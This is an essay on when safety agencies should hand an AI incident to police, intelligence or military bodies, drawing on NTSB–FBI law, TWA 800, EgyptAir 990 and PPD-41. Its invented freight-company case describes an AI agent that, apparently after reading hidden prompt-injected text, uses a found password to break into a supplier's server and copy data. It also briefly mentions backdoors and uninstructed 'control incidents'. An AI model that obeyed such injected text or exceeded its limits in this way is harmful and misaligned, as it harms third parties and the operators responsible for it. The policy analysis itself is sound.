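# When should a safety agency hand an AI incident to police, intelligence or military authorities?

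## Safety inquiries, criminal investigations and what it means to lead

When an aircraft crashes or a computer network fails, several government bodies usually respond, each with a different job. Some try to limit the damage, while others investigate what went wrong so that it does not happen again. Police investigate whether anyone committed a crime, and intelligence services and the armed forces take an interest if a foreign state may be involved. Governments therefore have rules about who leads and when the lead changes. The best-known rule applies to American transport accidents, which are investigated by a civilian body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB hands the lead to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) once circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act.

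AI incidents raise the same problem. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on computers by itself to pursue a goal, may delete data, move money or break into another company's servers. An attacker may have steered it, somebody may have configured it badly, or it may have acted in a way that nobody asked for. A civilian safety body and a security agency (a law-enforcement, intelligence or military body) can then both claim the case. A rule for passing the case between them needs a trigger, which is a finding by a named official that transfers the lead, and a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence for that finding must be.

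The lead agency directs an investigation or response and settles conflicts over access, evidence and public statements. Investigative priority is narrower and means having the first claim on evidence, sites and witnesses. An agency with either role may still work with others. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB's investigations normally have priority over those of other federal agencies, which may take part but may not help decide the probable cause. If the NTSB loses priority to the FBI, it keeps its legal authority to investigate.

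### Response and investigation

Leading the response to an incident means stopping the harm, while leading the investigation means finding the cause. In 2016, two cybersecurity officials at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained the difference using a burning building, whose owner wants firefighters to put out the fire and, if it looks suspicious, police to find whoever set it.

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually known as PPD-41, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into lines of work that run at the same time. For significant incidents, it names a lead agency for each. The FBI, acting for the Justice Department, leads "threat response", which covers investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence and working out who was responsible. DHS leads "asset response", which covers giving the victim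 technical help, fixing weaknesses and warning others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The arrangement is still in place, and in its September 2026 cyber strategy the FBI cited it as the basis for its own role.

These roles carry quite different powers. A response lead in the DHS position mostly offers help. The victim still owns the damaged systems, and federal responders generally defer to the victim on notifying the public. In an AI incident, the developer's or operator's staff are likely to be the ones who can stop the harm, by revoking the agent's passwords, shutting it down or taking the model offline. A government response lead would depend on them unless a law gave it the power to order a shutdown.

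Whoever leads an investigation needs control of the evidence. The model is Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard for air accident investigations. The 2020 edition, reprinted by the French air accident bureau BEA, gives the investigator in charge "unhampered access" to the wreckage and flight recorders and "unrestricted control" over them. A safety investigator cannot bring charges, whereas criminal investigators can arrest people and, with a court's approval, search premises, seize equipment and intercept communications.

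The fire analogy makes the division between stopping harm and investigating it look cleaner than it is. PPD-41 gives the FBI some of the work of stopping harm, since the bureau's tasks include action against the immediate threat. DHS counted learning how the intruder broke in, a question about cause, among the firefighter's jobs. The directive's lists of activities also include no independent safety investigation that ends in a public finding of cause, so a country that copied PPD-41 for AI would have no equivalent of the NTSB.

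### Why safety and criminal inquiries pull apart

In an invented case, a freight company lets an AI agent settle its invoices. One night the agent finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to enter a supplier's server and copies the customer database. The freight company's log file records every document the agent opened, every command it ran and the notes it wrote. Twelve minutes before the break-in, the agent had opened an email containing a line of white text on a white background, which a human reader would not see.

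A safety investigator and a detective have different but legitimate uses for the log. The investigator wants to learn why the agent could access the password, why no monitor stopped it and whether other companies that use the same model are at risk. She wants to publish the sequence of events, including the hidden text, by the next morning. The detective wants to learn who sent the email. He wants proof that nobody has altered the file since that night, and he wants the hidden text kept secret because a suspect's knowledge of it would help show who sent the email.

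Safety investigators and police may both want to interview the same person, such as an engineer who left a password in a folder. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame or punish, and it depends on witnesses speaking openly. Under Annex 13, prevention is its only objective, and it must stay separate from any proceedings over blame. Investigators' records of witness statements may be used only for accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. A note in the annex explains that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if such material is used for other purposes.

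A criminal investigation is meant to establish whether a crime was committed and by whom, using evidence a court will accept. The engineer may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate him, and a competent lawyer will probably advise him to refuse. He may have reason to fear prosecution even if he meant no harm. After an airliner crashed on take-off from Milan in icy conditions in 1987, Italian prosecutors charged the dead pilots with murder and obtained convictions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

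Few people in aviation ask for complete immunity, though. A safety lawyer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation around 2012 argued that the industry would not and should not have it, and that evidence of wilful misconduct or gross negligence can properly go to the justice system. The confidentiality of interviews also varies. *An Introduction to the NTSB* (Kontanis, 2022), a set of slides by one of the agency's division chiefs, lists the contents of interviews among the facts that NTSB staff give the press.

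A parallel criminal investigation also makes public release "complicated", as Kontanis notes. The NTSB briefs reporters at least once a day in the early phase of a major investigation, and after the crash of Asiana Flight 214 its staff held seven briefings and gave more than a hundred interviews. By law it must put its accident reports online free of charge, and if a report takes more than two years it must explain the delay to Congress. Detectives have good reasons to withhold information, because suspects can learn from an early account what the police know, and it can influence the memory of witnesses who have yet to testify.

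Parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason that final air accident reports come late or never appear, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The firm says some states treat the criminal case as overriding Annex 13. ICAO reported in March 2026 that states had ended some safety investigations, or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and that final reports were delayed or missing as a result. It amended the annex because of concern over recent crashes in which deliberate interference was suspected. The changes, which apply from November 2028, confirm that safety investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

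A safety body can also act sooner than a prosecutor. It can warn every operator of a model based on a likely explanation, because if that explanation is wrong, the operators will only have taken some unnecessary precautions. A prosecutor who acts on a likely explanation may lose the case for good. Repairs can also damage evidence. Wiping the supplier's server and resetting its passwords protects customers but may erase the intruder's traces.

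Some of this is easier to manage with AI than with aircraft. Annex 13 resolves disputes over a flight recorder by having a judicial official carry it to the laboratory, so that the official keeps custody throughout. Log files do not need this arrangement, because technicians can copy them exactly, record a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes, and give each inquiry its own copy. Copying does not settle who may publish the contents, and it does not help the engineer. It also does not work for evidence that exists only while a system is running, such as the working memory of an agent that someone is about to shut down.

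### Attack, accident or autonomous misbehaviour

In an attack, a person means to cause harm and uses or subverts an AI system to do it. The hidden line in the freight company's email would be an example if it contained instructions to the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A backdoor, which is a concealed behaviour that somebody has planted in a model, would be another. An attack may concern more than one security agency because, as the FBI points out, the same intrusion can be a crime, an intelligence operation and a threat to national security.

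In an accident, something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, and nobody intends the harm. If an engineer had mistakenly set the agent to fetch invoices from the supplier's server, the agent would have worked as configured.

Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful conduct by an AI system that no person directed or intended. Older schemes did not give it a separate category. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, reproduce a 2021 scheme that sorts AI failures into intentional and unintentional and lists "unauthorized decisions" in the same column as user error. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a separate category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant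 uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Actions caused by prompt injections or deliberate backdoors therefore count as instructed, and the guidance does not treat them as primarily control incidents.

The categories overlap in real cases. NIST, NSA and CISA say a control incident can take the form of an agent exploiting a weakness that exists only because of human error. A control incident can also cause a cybersecurity incident when the agent breaks into someone else's system. The agencies define a control incident by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or its information.

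That difference in position largely explains why the origin is so often unknown when somebody must name a lead. The supplier in the invented case can see only that a valid password came in from outside and data went out. A criminal, a misconfigured script and a wayward agent could all leave that trace. The freight company can see more, but to call the event uninstructed it must rule out every adversary, and an instruction could be in any document the agent read or, with a backdoor, in the model itself. Running the agent again may not help, because it can behave differently on the same task. Somebody must choose the first lead within hours, but attribution, the finding of who or what caused the incident with a stated degree of confidence, may take weeks.

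### Standards of proof and levels of confidence

Because the cause is uncertain, a transfer rule must specify how much evidence is enough. American law has several standards of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, which an officer can put into words, that would make a sensible person suspect a crime | A brief police stop |
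| Reasonable indication | Specific facts that point to a past, present or coming crime | Opening a full FBI investigation under older guidelines; the NTSB–FBI rule |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, on the known facts, that a person committed a crime or that a search will find evidence of one | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits |
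| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Civil cases with grave consequences, such as commitment to a psychiatric hospital |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that a reasonable person would act on | A criminal conviction |

The entries in the upper half of the table govern what investigators may do during an investigation, and those in the lower half govern what a court may conclude at the end.

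Reasonable indication is the least familiar of these standards. The section of the U.S. Code behind the NTSB–FBI rule uses the phrase "reasonably indicate" without defining it. The best guide is the Justice Department's *Attorney General's Guidelines on General Crimes, Racketeering Enterprise and Domestic Security/Terrorism Investigations*, an archived text that later guidelines have replaced. It describes the standard as "substantially lower than probable cause" but requires an objective, factual basis, so a hunch is not enough. An agent could consider anything that a prudent investigator would. Without a reasonable indication, the FBI could open only a short preliminary inquiry, in which agents could interview a suspect or watch him in public but could not open his mail or tap his telephone. The guidelines do not rank reasonable indication against reasonable suspicion. Both require specific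 facts, so the order of the top two rows is open to argument.

Intelligence agencies use levels of confidence instead of this ladder when they attribute an attack. Each level describes the quality of the information behind a judgement. High confidence means the information is good and usually comes from several sources, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but too thin or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful origin.

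Confidence is also separate from likelihood. Analysts can judge that a foreign service was probably behind an intrusion but hold that view with low confidence because the evidence comes from one informant. Confidence levels don't convert to legal standards in any fixed way. An agency may have high confidence based on an intercepted call that it will never disclose in court, while a detective may have probable cause based on an admissible log file and no secret sources. A rule that lets either kind of finding transfer the lead has to define the intelligence threshold by likelihood and confidence, and the criminal threshold by a legal standard.

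### Handing over an accident, keeping a crime

An official applying a transfer rule can make two opposite mistakes. If she hands over an accident, the engineer stops talking, the hidden text or bad setting stays in a sealed file, and other companies keep running the same agent with the same flaw. If she keeps a criminal case, the attacker may still be inside the supplier's network and may learn from a public briefing how much investigators know. Evidence disappears, and a defence lawyer will later ask who handled the log and whether the engineer knew he was a suspect when he spoke.

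A lower standard of proof leads to fewer missed crimes but more mistaken handovers. No standard prevents both errors while the cause remains in doubt. The harm each error does depends on how much the safety body loses in a transfer. If it loses the case altogether, as happened in some of the investigations that worried ICAO, one mistaken handover can mean that nobody ever publishes a cause. A mistaken handover does much less harm if the safety body loses only its first claim on the evidence and continues its investigation.

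## How the NTSB yields to the FBI

In November 2000, after two crashes that had left the FBI's role in dispute, Congress wrote the rule under which the NTSB yields to the FBI. The rule is three short subparagraphs, at 49 U.S.C. 1131(a)(2), and small choices of wording in them matter a good deal.

### What the three clauses require

Subparagraph (A) gives the NTSB priority over other federal agencies in investigating aircraft, highway, railroad and pipeline accidents, and other transport accidents that the Board takes up because they are catastrophic or recurring. It does not cover major marine casualties, where the NTSB shares the work with the Coast Guard. Because it binds only the federal government, it gives the NTSB no priority over state police or foreign prosecutors.

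Section 1131(a)(3) lets other agencies keep their own powers to investigate and approach witnesses directly. The FBI therefore doesn't need a transfer to open a case, but a transfer gives its investigation priority over the NTSB's.

When the NTSB has priority, its own regulation, 49 CFR 831.5 (as reproduced by FindLaw), gives it the first right to wreckage, information and witnesses, and "exclusive authority" to decide when and how to test evidence. The Transportation Department objected to similar language in an earlier draft, arguing that priority does not let the Board decide how another agency gathers all its information. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the notice that adopted the current regulation, says the Board redrafted the section to follow the statute more closely. The adopted version still gives the Board exclusive authority over testing.

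Under subparagraph (B), the NTSB must give up investigative priority to the FBI if the Attorney General determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that the accident "may have been caused by an intentional criminal act" and notifies the Board. The Attorney General must consult the NTSB's chair about the determination but does not need the chair's consent. The NTSB may go on investigating after it gives up priority. FBI agents at the scene cannot make the determination on their own authority, but in practice an official below the Attorney General may make it, because the Attorney General can generally delegate functions within the Justice Department.

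The standard is low for two reasons. "Reasonably indicate" requires much less than probable cause, and the circumstances need only indicate that a crime *may* have caused the accident, not that one probably did.

The suspected act must be intentional. If prosecutors suspect only negligence, even criminal negligence, the NTSB keeps priority in the investigation. A mechanic who knowingly signs off a repair he never made is a harder case, because he acted on purpose but did not want the plane to crash. Congress did not define "intentional criminal act", and the uncertainty about intent is much greater when the actor is an AI system.

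Subparagraph (C) applies before any transfer of priority. If a federal law-enforcement agency merely suspects an intentional criminal act and tells the Board, the Board must work with that agency to preserve the evidence. Any such agency can notify the Board without the Attorney General's involvement, and the Board keeps priority. The duty covers aircraft, highway, railroad and pipeline accidents, but not the catch-all category of other transport accidents.

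Suppose a cargo plane crashes in a field and an FBI agent notices scorching on a door frame. The FBI can report its suspicion that afternoon. The NTSB still leads the investigation, but it must work with the bureau to protect the frame, for example by making sure nobody washes it or cuts it up. Two days later, a laboratory finds explosive residue on the frame, and the Attorney General consults the chair and notifies the Board. From then on, the FBI has priority in examining the frame and interviewing the people who loaded the plane, while NTSB investigators can keep mapping the wreckage and working out how the aircraft broke up.

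The statutory paragraph sets no deadline for the Attorney General's decision or for the handover, and it doesn't list the evidence the NTSB must hand over. It also doesn't require written reasons or provide a procedure for returning priority to the NTSB if the suspicion proves unfounded. The regulation doesn't address these omissions. It makes an exception for suspected crimes in its sentence on priority, but not in its sentences on first access and exclusive testing. The NTSB presumably loses those rights too, since the FBI's priority would otherwise mean little, but a lawyer for the NTSB could argue that it keeps them.

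Some descriptions of the rule are also imprecise. OSHA (2021), the federal workplace safety agency, describes the exception in its agreement with the NTSB as covering cases "involving an intentional criminal act", which omits both the Attorney General's role and the low standard. The slides by Kontanis mention a "formal transfer process to FBI", after which law enforcement leads and the NTSB contributes expertise to the criminal investigation, a smaller role than the statute allows. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a guide for staff, gave the Board a larger role. Where evidence indicated a crime, the Board would still investigate as far as it needed to determine probable cause and address safety concerns.

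### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 bound for Paris exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB had statutory priority, and the law at the time contained no procedure for removing it. The NTSB and the FBI ran parallel investigations, and the FBI set many of the terms for both.

The FBI had reasons to move fast. Witnesses described flare-like objects in the sky, and missile analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency told the bureau that many of the descriptions fitted a shoulder-launched missile. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in Manhattan for plotting to blow up twelve American airliners. Anyone who had fired a missile might still have been under the flight path of one of the country's busiest airports. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in 1999, Lewis Schiliro, then head of the FBI's New York office, argued that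 an aggressive criminal investigation was necessary whether the chance of a crime was "10 percent or 90 percent" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800*, 2000).

The FBI controlled access to the hangar at Calverton, Long Island, where investigators laid out the wreckage. It banned outside cameras and insisted on developing all film itself. Michael Marx, then head of the NTSB's materials laboratory, testified that he never received the photographs he had asked an FBI photographer to take in October 1996. Schiliro said the bureau needed to keep the negatives in case a picture became evidence. The FBI's teams were also the first to handle the recovered debris. Henry Hughes, the NTSB investigator who led the reconstruction of the cabin interior, said that most of these teams had little or no forensic training. He said that victims' clothing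 went mouldy when a refrigerated truck ran out of fuel, and that an agent flattened a piece of wreckage with a hammer. Schiliro accepted that there had been some mistakes in an operation that recovered about a million pieces.

The FBI controlled access to the eyewitnesses even more tightly. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* on the crash, the Board gave up its plan to interview them in its usual way because criminal investigators wanted confidentiality. One NTSB investigator read the FBI's notes and briefed colleagues. In November 1996 the FBI agreed to let a small NTSB group see the records with names blacked out. The Board wanted to present witness information at a public hearing in December 1997, but left it out after the FBI objected.

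In April 1998 the NTSB received a fuller set of records, which contained 736 witness accounts. These were summaries written by FBI agents, some of whom had worked from suggested questions such as "How long did the missile fly?" The Board learned who the witnesses were about 21 months after the crash, and it chose to re-interview only one of them, an airline captain who had seen the explosion from the air.

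NTSB specialists still led the engineering study of how the aircraft broke up. The criminal inquiry did not stop the Board from warning the industry. In December 1996, eleven months before the FBI finished, the Board issued safety recommendations on flammable vapour in fuel tanks.

Several findings had made a bomb or missile look plausible, and the Board's report deals with each of them.

| What suggested a bomb or missile | How the NTSB explained it |
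|---|---|
| The aircraft broke up suddenly, with no distress call | A fuel tank explosion can do the same. The last sound on the cockpit recording resembled sounds from earlier break-ups, including fuel tank explosions |
| 258 witnesses saw a streak of light | Most accounts fitted the burning aircraft itself, after the first explosion. In 38 of them the streak rose almost vertically, which did not fit its calculated path |
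| Three pieces of wreckage carried traces of explosives | The traces probably came from contamination, and no piece showed the pitting or cratering that a bomb leaves |
| One radar site recorded unexplained objects nearby | The objects never crossed the aircraft's position, and the other five radars covering the area did not record them. They were reflections of airliners elsewhere |
| The rebuilt fuselage had holes in it | Most of the metal from the large holes was still attached and had folded back. No gap was big enough to hide the damage from a bomb or warhead |

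The explosive traces mattered most at the time. The FBI announced them on 23 and 30 August 1996, saying both times that it could not conclude that a bomb had brought the aircraft down. In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the bureau, which had not known, that police in St. Louis had used the same 747 to train bomb-sniffing dogs in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Flight 800 Investigation* reported that the test packages included PETN, one of the explosives in the traces. According to an NTSB letter, the dog handler had spilled small amounts on board.

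Donald Kerr, head of the FBI laboratory, told senators in 1999 that this solved the puzzle. The NTSB was less sure, because FAA tests had shown that such residue disappears after two days in sea water, and the contaminated pieces had very likely been under water for longer. The Board thought it quite possible that the traces came from the military ships, vehicles and clothing used in the recovery. It never identified the source, but it ruled out a bomb because the wreckage lacked the damage a blast would have caused. Under the present rule, such traces would be strong grounds for a transfer, even though in this case they had nothing to do with the crash.

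The FBI closed its active inquiry into the TWA Flight 800 crash on 18 November 1997, after sixteen months and more than 7,000 interviews. James Kallstrom, who led it, told reporters that "we ran out of things to do", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997). The bureau had found no sign of high-explosive damage, a warhead explosion or a missile impact. This left the NTSB as the only agency investigating, as Lopez noted in the aviation magazine *Flight International*, although the FBI said it would resume its inquiry if new information justified it. In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank. It could not be certain what had ignited the vapour, but thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank.

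Whether sixteen months was too long is still debatable. Marx thought the bomb and missile theories had become unreasonable by the autumn of 1996, once most of the wreckage was in the hangar. In January 1997 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates far more explosions than the FBI, wrote a report blaming mechanical failure. Kallstrom called it premature. The FBI said it sent the NTSB a copy that March, but the NTSB had no record of receiving one. Yet Andrew Vita, the ATF official who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, declined to accuse the FBI of dragging out the investigation. He said this would be unfair without knowing what intelligence the FBI had.

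### EgyptAir Flight 990

On 31 October 1999, an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Because it crashed in international waters, Annex 13 made Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, responsible for investigating. Egypt delegated the investigation to the NTSB.

Two weeks later investigators had the cockpit voice recorder, which suggested that a relief first officer had been alone at the controls when the dive began and had repeated an Arabic phrase meaning roughly "I rely on God". The NTSB's chair, Jim Hall, prepared to pass the lead to the FBI, but Egyptian officials objected. They disputed the sinister reading of the phrase and asked for their own experts to study the recording first. Hall postponed the transfer, and it never took place.

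In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's movements of the flight controls and said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected that finding and argued that the cause was a mechanical fault in the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down.

The evidence alone made at least a respectable case for a handover. A pilot alone in the cockpit, a dive with no distress call and a recording that many listeners took as a sign of a deliberate act would probably amount to a reasonable indication. The handover stalled because Egypt, which had given the NTSB its authority to investigate, objected. No statute then named an official who had to decide. Under the 2000 rule, the Attorney General would have decided. Egypt could have protested through diplomats, but the statute gives a foreign state no formal say.

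A faster handover may not have served anyone better. The chief suspect was dead, so unless he had accomplices there was nobody to prosecute. The NTSB tested the theory of an elevator fault in detail and published its reasoning. The public would not have gotten that analysis from a closed criminal file.

### The Act of November 2000 and the missing agreement

The NTSB and the FBI had an agreement on accident investigations dating from 1977, but it evidently did not prevent the trouble at Calverton. By early 1999 the two agencies were discussing a new agreement and planning to train each other's staff. At the May hearing Senator Charles Grassley asked Schiliro about a proposed law under which the NTSB would investigate every transport accident until evidence of a crime arose. Schiliro called the idea valid but warned that much of what the FBI knows about a possible attack comes from informants,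 foreign governments and electronic intelligence rather than from the crash site.

The Act of 1 November 2000 added subparagraphs (B) and (C). Its wording allows for Schiliro's concern, since "circumstances" can include an intercepted call as well as wreckage. The Act also required the two agencies to revise their 1977 agreement within a year, and gave the NTSB and the Coast Guard the same deadline to decide who would lead investigations of major marine accidents. The resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) between the NTSB and the Coast Guard came out ten months late.

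The FBI agreement is harder to trace. In December 2003 Congress again ordered the agencies to revise "their 1977 agreement" within a year, and this time to send a copy to committees in both chambers. That phrasing suggests that nobody had carried out the first order. So does the NTSB's 2002 manual, whose page on suspected crimes mentions no agreement with the FBI, although the following pages cite agreements with other agencies on space launches and underwater recovery.

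The 2003 Act also covered the care of victims' families, which the original rule had omitted. That duty now passes to the agency that takes priority if it is willing and able, and the NTSB must help.

A brief search found neither the text of the 1977 agreement nor any revision of it. Such an agreement would naturally include the deadlines, evidence lists and return procedure that the statute lacks, so the two agencies may have settled these between themselves. If they did, anyone who copied only the statute would leave those terms out.

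### 11 September 2001

The new rule was ten months old when hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001. It was clear without laboratory tests that the crashes were intentional. The FBI led the investigation, and the NTSB provided technical help, including work on the flight recorders and flight paths. According to the Board's public entries for the four flights, the FBI had jurisdiction and controlled the material that the NTSB produced, and the Board planned no report and no public docket of evidence.

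That was a sensible division of labour, and other bodies later gave the public a detailed account. It also showed that the NTSB may continue its investigation but doesn't have to. On the one occasion when the criminal cause was beyond doubt, the Board chose not to publish its own findings.

### Two other wordings

Under Annex 13, an investigator in charge who learns or suspects that unlawful interference was involved must immediately ensure that the aviation security authorities of the states concerned are told. "Unlawful interference" is aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage. The American rule has no equivalent duty. Subparagraph (C) covers notice from the police to the NTSB, and an NTSB investigator who privately suspects such an act has only a general obligation to exchange appropriate information with other agencies in good time.

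Informing the authorities does not transfer the lead, and the annex leaves each state to decide who takes charge afterwards. Under the annex, states should also recognise that safety investigators and judicial authorities must coordinate, especially over evidence that needs to be recorded and analysed quickly.

Article 12 of EU Regulation 996/2010 includes the same duty to inform as the American paragraph and adds most of what that paragraph omits. The safety investigator must immediately share relevant information with the competent authorities, subject to protections for sensitive records such as witness statements. The investigator may also hand over material if those authorities request it. The safety authority keeps the right to continue its investigation, in coordination with whoever now controls the site.

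Under the same article, when a judicial investigation opens, the safety investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders and physical evidence, and a judicial official may accompany them to the laboratory. The judicial authority must agree to any test that would alter or destroy an item. If it does not agree within two weeks at most, the safety investigator goes ahead, though national law can change this. Where judges have the power to seize evidence, the safety investigator must have immediate and unlimited access to it. That rule would have helped an NTSB metallurgist in the Calverton hangar.

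EU member states must ensure that their safety and judicial authorities agree in advance on how to handle access to the site, preserve evidence, exchange information and settle disputes. Each state must send these arrangements to the European Commission. Vita asked for much the same in 1999, when he complained that agencies too often argued at the scene over who led, and that the outcome often decided whose laboratory got the evidence.

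The European approach was severely tested in March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing 150 people. Within two days the prosecutor in Marseille had publicly blamed the co-pilot. Although the crime was no longer in doubt, safety questions remained, and the French bureau BEA continued its investigation. Its final report, published a year later, included recommendations on when doctors should break confidentiality over an unfit pilot.

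The European text is weaker in that it does not name anyone to decide who leads the investigation, so that depends on national law and the advance arrangements.

### What the low standard and the single decision-maker achieve

The 2000 rule followed complaints about an FBI takeover, but it would have made that takeover lawful. If the rule had been in force in July 1996, the Attorney General could almost certainly have used it within days. The missile analysts' view of the witness accounts would probably have been enough, and the explosive traces would have removed most doubt by the end of August.

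A formal notice would still have helped, because it would have settled whose rules applied and put a senior official's name on the decision. Marx told the senators that, as he understood it, the NTSB led until somebody declared a criminal act. Nobody ever declared one, so for sixteen months people in the hangar worked under FBI restrictions whose legal basis was in doubt.

The low standard suits the early days of a case, when evidence is perishable and an attacker may strike again. It also lets through false alarms, and in TWA 800 the NTSB's right to continue its own investigation only partly made up for this. The Board issued its fuel tank recommendations while the criminal inquiry was still running, but it never had a proper chance to interview the eyewitnesses. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* quotes an unnamed witness who wrote at the time that the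 FBI was "risking hundreds of lives", because about a hundred other aircraft had the same wiring. Grassley called the investigation "a model of failure". Schiliro called it one of the finest the bureau had ever conducted, but conceded that the FBI would do some things differently.

Giving the decision to one person ends arguments at the scene. The Attorney General can also weigh secret intelligence that a safety board might never see. But the Attorney General supervises the FBI, so the same department makes the decision and gains from it. The only check in the text is the NTSB chair's right to be consulted, and no outside body reviews the result.

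A less visible weakness is that nobody has to make the determination. In 1996 the FBI came to dominate the case because it had more people and controlled the building, without any legal transfer. Hughes said that FBI and other personnel in the hangar outnumbered NTSB investigators by about a hundred to one. The present rule would not prevent a repeat, because a security agency that already controls the evidence has little reason to ask for a formal finding. A rule that borrows the American trigger should therefore also include the European guarantee of access, and the guarantee should apply from the first hour, whether or not anyone has declared a crime.

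## Setting the first lead agency before the cause is known

Some agency must hold the lead before a trigger can move it to another. This default lead keeps the case while the cause is unknown. Its influence can outlast a transfer, because the first agency to arrive collects the logs, talks to the engineers and gives the public its first explanation.

Governments have used three approaches to decide who responds first when the cause is unknown. Aviation authorities presume an accident until someone finds otherwise. American cyber policy gives each agency a fixed role, whatever the cause. When a disease outbreak looks suspicious, American health officials and the FBI investigate it together.

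### Presuming an accident

After an air crash in the United States, local police and fire crews control the site for the first hour, but the NTSB already has priority over other federal agencies. It keeps that priority unless the Attorney General finds signs of an intentional crime. The safety investigation can therefore start before anyone has decided whether the crash was a crime, and it continues if the evidence stays ambiguous.

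The presumption suits aviation because most crashes are accidents and the NTSB has trained investigators on call. Nobody can say with confidence that most serious AI incidents are accidents. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, point out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Until it has one, it cannot compare the number of AI-enabled attacks with the number of malfunctions.

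A salmonella outbreak in 1984 shows a risk of this default. That autumn, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill, many of them after eating from restaurant salad bars. Health investigators considered sabotage, but they looked for the usual explanation, found evidence that fitted it, and thought infected food handlers were the likelier source. About a year later, the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his followers, and a criminal investigation found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

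Presuming an attack can mislead too. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, officials and the public speculated about a sophisticated foreign operation. According to Egan and Nie, months of investigation showed that poor implementation had left the system open to an amateur attack, and that nobody had stolen any data. Because both an attack and poor implementation were involved, a rule that forced officials to choose between "attack" and "accident" on the first night would have served them badly either way.

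### A fixed job for each agency

PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, avoids that choice by letting three agencies start work in the first hour of a significant incident. The FBI investigates, CISA (the cybersecurity agency within DHS) helps the victim, and the intelligence director's office provides intelligence support. Whichever federal agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others that need to know.

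The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the data on them or the equipment they control. The definition does not require an attacker. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. The agencies can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that coordinates their work without changing any agency's legal authority. They formed one in December 2020, within days of learning that intruders had entered federal networks through a software update from the company SolarWinds.

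No agency leads the whole response, so there is no overall lead to transfer when new evidence about the cause emerges. Each agency keeps its role, but the evidence can change how much work it has. If an employee's mistake turns out to be responsible, the FBI has less to do and CISA's work continues. If the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service, all three agencies have more to do.

The directive still stands, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not mention it.

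Assigning jobs in advance fails when an incident needs work that the directive gave to nobody. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CISA passed on repair advice, but there was no adversary for the FBI to pursue, and the main public account of the cause came from CrowdStrike. If an AI agent did similar damage without anyone's instruction, the same work would again be left unassigned. The only government investigators on the case would be FBI agents, so an engineer who needed to admit a mistake would be talking to the police from the first interview.

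The directive may not cover some AI incidents. If an AI system recommends the wrong drug doses while every computer in the hospital works normally, it is hard to call the result a cyber incident.

### Investigating together from the first suspicion

The Oregon case and the anthrax letters of 2001 were among the reasons American health officials and the FBI began to work more closely. When the first anthrax victim fell ill in Florida that October, the US health secretary told reporters that the case appeared isolated and mentioned that the man had drunk from a stream. The letters eventually killed five people. The FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, have since published a joint handbook for investigating outbreaks that may have been deliberate.

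A state or local health department normally leads in the first hour, since the CDC usually joins at a state's invitation. A doctor may have reported a case of smallpox, which no longer occurs naturally, or a cluster of illness that fits no familiar pattern. The health department calls the nearest FBI field office, where one agent is the coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The FBI can also be the one to call the health department, for instance if police find a suspicious powder. FBI headquarters then holds a conference call with the CDC and other specialists to judge whether the threat is credible.

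From that point, health officials and the FBI can work together. An epidemiologist and an FBI agent may interview a patient jointly, because both need to know where the patient ate, whom they met and when they fell ill. Laboratories test samples and record who has handled each one, so that the results can be used in court. Each agency keeps its own authority. If the evidence points to a deliberate act, the FBI leads the criminal investigation while health officials continue tracing the disease and protecting the people exposed to it.

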